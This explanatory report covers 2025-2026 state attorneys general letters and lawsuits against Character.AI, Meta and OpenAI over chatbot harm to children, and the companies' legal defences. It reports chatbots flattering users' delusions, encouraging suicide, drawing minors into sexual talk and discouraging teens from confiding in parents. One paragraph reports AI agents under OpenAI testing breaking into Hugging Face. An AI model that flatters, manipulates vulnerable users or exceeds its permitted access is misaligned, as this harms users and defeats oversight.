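The signers cited two main sources for this mechanism. The first is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, a research paper by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues on language models' tendency to match users' beliefs. The second is a May 2025 OpenAI post explaining how a ChatGPT update, which the company withdrew within days, had become too eager to please. OpenAI's account of its own failure is strong evidence that the mechanism is real, but it is not evidence that the mechanism caused any particular death on the signers' list.

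Sycophancy can explain why a chatbot described in the letter would assure a frightened user that he is sane and his theory is true. It is a much weaker explanation for the Character.AI conversations. In one, a chatbot based on Eeyore told a 13-year-old that the only guests at her birthday party had come to mock her, which is the opposite of flattery. A chatbot that threatens a child's parents may be following the persona its creator wrote, and training it to flatter less would not necessarily stop the threats.

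The definition of "delusional output" is more problematic because it covers any output that is "either false or likely to mislead the user", including anthropomorphic outputs, which make the software seem human. That includes a wrong date in a history answer and nearly everything a chatbot says about itself while playing a fictional character. The signers wrote that developers must ensure their models do not provide such outputs, a standard that no chatbot on the market could meet. Several of the specific requests apply only to "dangerous" or "potentially harmful" outputs, but the letter does not explain how to identify them.

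The signers were far more specific about the law than in August. They cited duties to warn users, avoid selling defective products, refrain from unfair or deceptive practices, and protect children's privacy. They also cited criminal laws against encouraging crimes or suicide, and licensing rules for mental health advice. Some citations are odd, including one to an Arizona statute, although Arizona did not sign. Another is to Vermont's new children's design code, which was not due to take effect until January 2027, so no company could yet have violated it.

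### Which safeguards outsiders could check

The signers wanted each company to commit to sixteen changes by 16 January 2026 and to meet with their offices. Some of the changes would be much easier than others for people outside the company to confirm.

| What the signers asked for | Number | Can outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent on-screen warnings, notices to users exposed to harmful outputs, no unlawful content for child accounts, conversations suited to the user's age | 4 | Largely, by using the product or testing it with child accounts |
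| Published incident logs and response times, data sources and known weaknesses, safety results before release, and a protocol for alerting parents, police or professionals | 4 | They can see whether a company publishes, but not whether it is complete |
| Independent audits, child-safety assessments and testing before release | 1 | Yes, if the company gives the auditors real access |
| Internal policies, rater training, safety tests, recall procedures, named executives, complaint channels, and safety decisions kept apart from revenue | 7 | Hardly, without documents or testimony |

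The largest group of requests is the hardest to verify, because a company could write a policy on sycophancy, name an executive and truthfully report that it had complied without changing how its chatbot behaves. The training request also addresses only part of the signers' own explanation, since a company can train its paid raters but not the millions of users who click a thumbs-up.

The letter's most useful requests for protecting children are the fourteenth, age-appropriate conversation, and the sixteenth, a ban on unlawful content for child accounts. An attorney general's staff could test compliance with both in an afternoon. No company appears to have published its answer to the letter.

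### What the companies changed, and why

Meta made its first changes in the spring, after the Journal shared its test results and before any attorney general had written to the company. Engadget's *Meta is re-training its AI so it won't discuss self-harm* reports that in late August Meta said it would stop its AI from discussing self-harm, suicide and disordered eating with teenagers or having romantic conversations with them. Meta would also keep teenagers away from user-made characters that might behave inappropriately. It called these rules interim and conceded that its earlier ones had been inadequate, according to The Decoder (2025). The Journal had reported that in late 2024 Zuckerberg approved barring registered teenage accounts from user-made chatbots, which suggests that Meta had not fully carried out that decision.

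In October, Meta announced parental controls and said that its PG-13 content limits for teenagers would also apply to AI chats. Fortune (2025) reported that children's advocates were sceptical.

The August rules came only a few days after the 44-state letter, but that month Reuters had also published its story, Texas had sent its demands, and senators had written to Zuckerberg, as Semafor reported. On 28 August Common Sense Media (2025), a nonprofit that reviews media for families, advised that nobody under 18 should use Meta AI. The letter probably added to the pressure, but press reporting seems more likely to have started the changes. Meta twice acted after reporters showed it their findings, and its rules on romantic role-play did not change after the May letter.

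OpenAI also announced new protections for teenagers around this time. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* connects them with a lawsuit by the parents of a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT before his death. The parents filed the suit the day after the August letter, and it is at least as plausible a cause of the new protections as pressure from the attorneys general.

Character.AI made the largest change by ending open-ended chat for under-18s. It announced on 29 October that the ban would take full effect by 25 November, and that until then it would limit teenagers to two hours of chat a day, then less as the date approached. It would also introduce age checks, and teenagers could still make videos and stories with characters. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) noted that the decision followed a growing number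 of lawsuits by families. The company had earlier introduced limits on sexual dialogue with minors in October 2024, on the same day that a family sued over a 14-year-old's death, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*.

The ban took effect two weeks before the December letter, so the letter cannot have caused it. The letter's signers quoted the ParentsTogether conversations but did not mention that Character.AI had since closed that kind of chat to accounts it identified as belonging to minors.

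MLex's *Character.AI to introduce age assurance, block under-18s from general chat* (2025) reports that the company gave regulators' questions as one of its reasons for the change, so regulators deserve some of the credit. But the August letter contained no questions, and the six in the May letter were addressed to Meta. The Texas demand required answers, and in September the Federal Trade Commission ordered Character.AI, Meta, OpenAI and others to explain how they protected children who used chatbots as companions. The Texas demand and the FTC orders fit Character.AI's explanation better than any of the three letters.

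## The state lawsuits of 2026 and the companies' defences

The December letter gave chatbot companies until 16 January 2026 to commit to its safeguards. On 8 January, Kentucky sued Character Technologies, which ran Character.AI, in the first state lawsuit over harm from a chatbot. By the end of November, at least eleven other states had sued OpenAI over harm to children. None of these cases has reached trial, so the states' claims remain allegations.

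### Kentucky's case against Character.AI

Russell Coleman, Kentucky's Republican attorney general, sued the company and its two founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) mostly contrasts the company's public statements with its chatbots' alleged behaviour. In early 2024 the company stated on its website that its product "should never produce responses that are likely to harm users or others". A year earlier, Shazeer had predicted that the product would help lonely or depressed people. Coleman alleges that the chatbots instead encouraged suicide and self-injury and drew minors into sexual conversations, and that the company knew of the danger.

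Two of the five counts are brought under Kentucky's Consumer Protection Act, one for deceiving the public and one for exploiting children's data. Another is brought under the state's new data protection law, which requires parental consent for data from a child known to be under 13. That law had been in force for only a week, so on this count Coleman asked the court to declare that the company would break it by continuing its practices, and to order it to stop. The remaining counts allege breaches of older privacy laws and unjust enrichment. Coleman wants a permanent injunction, penalties of $2,000 for each wilful violation, and disgorgement (giving up profits made unlawfully).

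The Kentucky attorney general's office blacked out parts of the public complaint because they draw on documents the company had handed over in confidence. Kentucky therefore starts with better evidence of what the company knew than the 2025 letters had, since those relied on press reports and other people's tests.

Character.AI's best defence is probably the changes it made, most of which Coleman acknowledges. It added a pop-up that directs users who mention suicide to a helpline, and it limited minors to characters that its staff had reviewed. It then ended open-ended chat for under-18s six weeks before Kentucky sued. Coleman answers that teenagers can evade the ban and that the company could reverse it. The changes weaken the case for an injunction, but they would not excuse earlier deception if Kentucky proves it.

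The company's bankruptcy in October may matter more than any of this. Bankruptcy normally halts lawsuits against the debtor, but not those that governments bring to enforce laws such as consumer protection statutes. Kentucky can therefore still seek an injunction and a penalty, but it would have to collect the money through the bankruptcy process, and the winning bid for the company's platform was little more than $32 million. The founders are separate defendants, so Kentucky might also collect from them. Coleman also asked the court to bind the company's successors, although bankruptcy courts often let a buyer take assets free of earlier claims.

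### The suits against OpenAI

Florida's Republican attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) opens by citing OpenAI's web page for parents and replying, "Not so." According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), Uthmeier brought ten counts. They include deceptive practices, negligence and strict liability, which can make a manufacturer liable for a defective product even if it was not careless.

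On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They share outside lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Their main claim is that OpenAI assured the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when the company had reason to know otherwise. They allege that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, fed delusions and helped users plan suicide or violence. Arizona also alleges that it sometimes discouraged teenagers from confiding in their parents.

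The eight states also repeat the December letter's argument about sycophancy, but they treat sycophancy as a business decision. They allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and had it imitate emotion so that people would depend on it. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent, a claim Montana brings under its privacy law. Stanciuc (2026), in *'OpenAI is hurting kids'*, reports that the states also allege a public nuisance, an old legal claim against conduct that endangers the community. The states want changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties, damages and the deletion of data.

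Some of the states' requests have little to do with children. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The states cite that attack and ask the courts to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. A county judge would probably struggle to decide whether OpenAI had met that condition. The request also gives OpenAI an easy point to contest in cases that mainly allege ordinary false advertising.

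OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wanted to work with states on industry-wide policies, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). In August, the company had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards and parental controls. *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune, notes that all the incidents in the complaints may predate that version. The states doubt that the new version is any safer. A week before they sued, Common Sense Media had found that some of the new version's protections did not work as intended.

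Texas sued OpenAI and Altman on 23 October. Attorney General Ken Paxton brought one count under the Deceptive Trade Practices Act and one under the SCOPE Act, the Texas law on minors' data and parental controls. According to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026), he alleges that the free version of ChatGPT has no age verification and that the paid version never checks the age a user gives. He wants penalties, disgorgement and a ban on offering ChatGPT to minors in Texas. He also wants a court-approved evaluator to clear every new model before Texans can use it. OpenAI did not immediately respond to the Texas Tribune's request for comment.

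The deception count is the stronger of the two. The SCOPE Act applies to services where users interact socially with each other, which describes ChatGPT even less well than Character.AI. Paxton may point to features such as group chats, but most people use ChatGPT alone.

Oregon sued OpenAI over child safety in mid-November, according to *Oregon Is The Latest State To Sue OpenAI Over Child Safety* (Campbell, 2026). California sued the same week, but its Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns the attack on Hugging Face, not harm to children. More suits could follow, because 42 states led by New York are investigating OpenAI over product safety and privacy.

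### What counts as one violation

Kentucky's statute allows a penalty of up to $2,000 for each wilful violation, and the Texas statute up to $10,000. Neither figure means much until a court decides what one violation is. Suppose that a company published three false claims about safety, that 1,000 teenagers in the state used its chatbot, and that each of them had 50 harmful conversations. The maximum penalties would then be:

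| If each violation is | Violations | Kentucky | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| An advertisement | 3 | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| A user | 1,000 | $2 million | $10 million |
| A conversation | 50,000 | $100 million | $500 million |

The choice of unit changes the maximum penalty by a factor of almost 17,000, while the difference between the two states' rates changes it by a factor of five. A company would argue for counting advertisements, because the wrong in a deception case is the misleading statement. A state can reply that the statement misled each person who relied on it. Counting conversations suits a claim that the chatbot's behaviour was itself unfair, but a state would have to prove much more about what happened in them. Judges can set a penalty well below the maximum, and the Constitution forbids excessive fines.

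New Mexico's case against Meta over social media suggests that a jury might count violations per user. In 2026 a jury there imposed $375 million in civil penalties because Meta had told the public that its platforms were safe for children when, the state argued, it knew they were not. New Mexico law caps the penalty at $5,000 per violation, so the total implies at least 75,000 violations, which fits a count of users far better than a count of company statements.

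In August a judge ordered Meta to provide a further $567 million in relief, which brought the total to $942 million. That total comes from one state's case, and more than half of it is not a penalty for deception, although Newsroom America credits the whole sum to the consumer protection "playbook" that the eight states are now using against OpenAI. A chatbot company that faces a similar case could therefore be ordered to provide relief in addition to paying a penalty for each violation.

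Meta's settlement with nearly every state, also in August, is much larger. It could cost the company up to $18 billion and requires stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram. Forty-two attorneys general took part in the litigation, which began in 2023, and the states reached the settlement during a trial nearly three years later. Far fewer states are suing OpenAI over child safety, and they have to prove their claims about a different kind of product.

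### Section 230

Section 230 was social media companies' main legal defence for years, but it covers only content supplied by others, and ChatGPT's answers come from OpenAI's own model. During a Supreme Court argument in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that the law would not protect AI-generated content. Altman told a Senate committee that year that he did not think Section 230 was the right framework for AI.

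A company could still argue that the harmful part of a reply came from a user's prompt or a persona that a user wrote. Courts often ask whether a service materially contributed to what made the content unlawful, and a model that writes a suicide note on request has contributed substantially. Character.AI has more to gain from the argument than OpenAI because users created so many of its characters, but it did not rely on Section 230 when it asked a federal court to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the best-known private suit against it.

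The states have written their complaints to avoid a defence under Section 230, which does not protect a company's own statements. It would therefore not cover any statement by OpenAI to parents that ChatGPT was safe.

### Free speech

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024 after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. The companies argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal district judge in Orlando, let most of the case go ahead. She declined at that stage to hold that the output was speech, because the companies had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as such.

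Conway's ruling favoured the companies in some respects. She accepted that Character.AI could assert its users' right to receive speech. She allowed claims that the app was a defective product only where they concerned its design, such as a lack of age checks, and not the ideas expressed in it. She also let the deceptive-practices claim proceed, under the Florida statute that Uthmeier later used.

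Garcia and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, the same month Kentucky sued. No appeals court reviewed Conway's order, and because it is a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, it binds no other court. States can cite it to argue that their cases should proceed, but OpenAI can still argue that people have a right to receive a chatbot's answers whether or not the software itself has rights. That argument seems strong to me for most of what ChatGPT produces, including explanations of history and politics that would plainly be protected in a book.

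The states respond that the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial claims. This argument is strong against OpenAI's marketing claims, weaker when a state objects to the content of a conversation, and of little help in defending the broadest remedies. Paxton's proposed ban on minors using ChatGPT would block homework help as well as harmful content. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. In 2025 it upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites, but that decision concerned sexual material that states may already keep from children. Paxton would have a better chance with an order limited to sexual material of that kind, or with one that required OpenAI to describe its safeguards accurately.

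### Causation

Newsroom America expects OpenAI to argue, as Meta did, that the people harmed were in crisis long before they opened the app. This can be a serious defence in a suit over a single death, because the family has to show that the chatbot contributed to the death and that the person would not have died anyway.

An attorney general seeking penalties for deception usually has an easier task, because the state must show that a claim was likely to mislead people about something important but need not prove that it injured anyone in particular. Evidence that a teenager was already depressed would therefore not rebut an allegation that OpenAI exaggerated ChatGPT's safety.

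Causation matters again when states ask for more than penalties. Florida's negligence claim requires proof that OpenAI's carelessness caused harm, and the eight states that sued together must connect ChatGPT to the damages they seek and the public nuisance they allege. Weak evidence of causation could also persuade a judge to set a low penalty. The states might therefore win their deception claims but recover little of the money they want.

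### Preemption

Congress can override state law, and many technology companies want it to do so for AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. When the proposal was revived that November, 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026), an article by lawyers at O'Melveny.

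In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told his advisers to draft federal legislation to override them. It told the advisers not to propose overriding state laws on child safety. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself, so the administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress.

The state suits are fairly well placed to survive federal preemption because they mostly use general consumer protection laws. A federal law preempting AI-specific state rules would leave those laws in place unless Congress wrote it very broadly. The remedies are more vulnerable. If a Texas court made OpenAI submit each new model to an evaluator, Texas would in effect be licensing AI models, which is the kind of state-by-state control that supporters of preemption want to prevent.

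Claims about young children's data face a separate objection, because the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act overrides inconsistent state rules on collecting data from children under 13. But in 2022 the federal appeals court for the western states held that the Act allows state claims that enforce the same requirements. Kentucky's demand for parental consent looks consistent with the federal rule, and its data protection count refers to the federal Act.

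### The charge of political motive

Seven of the eight attorneys general who sued on 14 October are Republicans, as are those of Kentucky, Florida and Texas. Suspicion of a political motive is strongest in Texas, where Paxton sued OpenAI eleven days before an election in which he was the Republican candidate for the US Senate. Klibanoff (2026) noted in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* that Elon Musk, whose AI company competes with OpenAI, was funding Paxton's Senate campaign. Musk's chatbot, Grok, had let users make sexual deepfakes from photographs of people, including children. California opened an investigation, and 35 attorneys general wrote to Musk's company to demand stronger action. Klibanoff reported that Texas had taken no action against Musk.

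None of this proves that Musk's money influenced the lawsuit. Paxton had sued or settled with Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and Roblox within the previous year, so a case against the maker of the most popular chatbot fits his record. Why he has not acted over Grok is harder to explain on child-safety grounds.

Party politics does not explain the wider group of suits well. Democrats helped lead the August and December letters, and the attorneys general of Arizona and Oregon, who sued OpenAI over harm to children, are Democrats. The 42-state investigation led by New York also needs support from both parties.

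Private law firms may better explain why the cases look so alike. The eight states that sued on 14 October share counsel, Paxton hired outside lawyers, and Kentucky's firm, Motley Rice, helped lead the opioid and social media litigation. Such firms often work for a share of what a state recovers, which gives them a reason to offer the same case to many attorneys general and to choose defendants who can pay. OpenAI can raise these incentives in public, but they would be a weak defence in court, because a state with a poor motive can still prove that a company misled parents.
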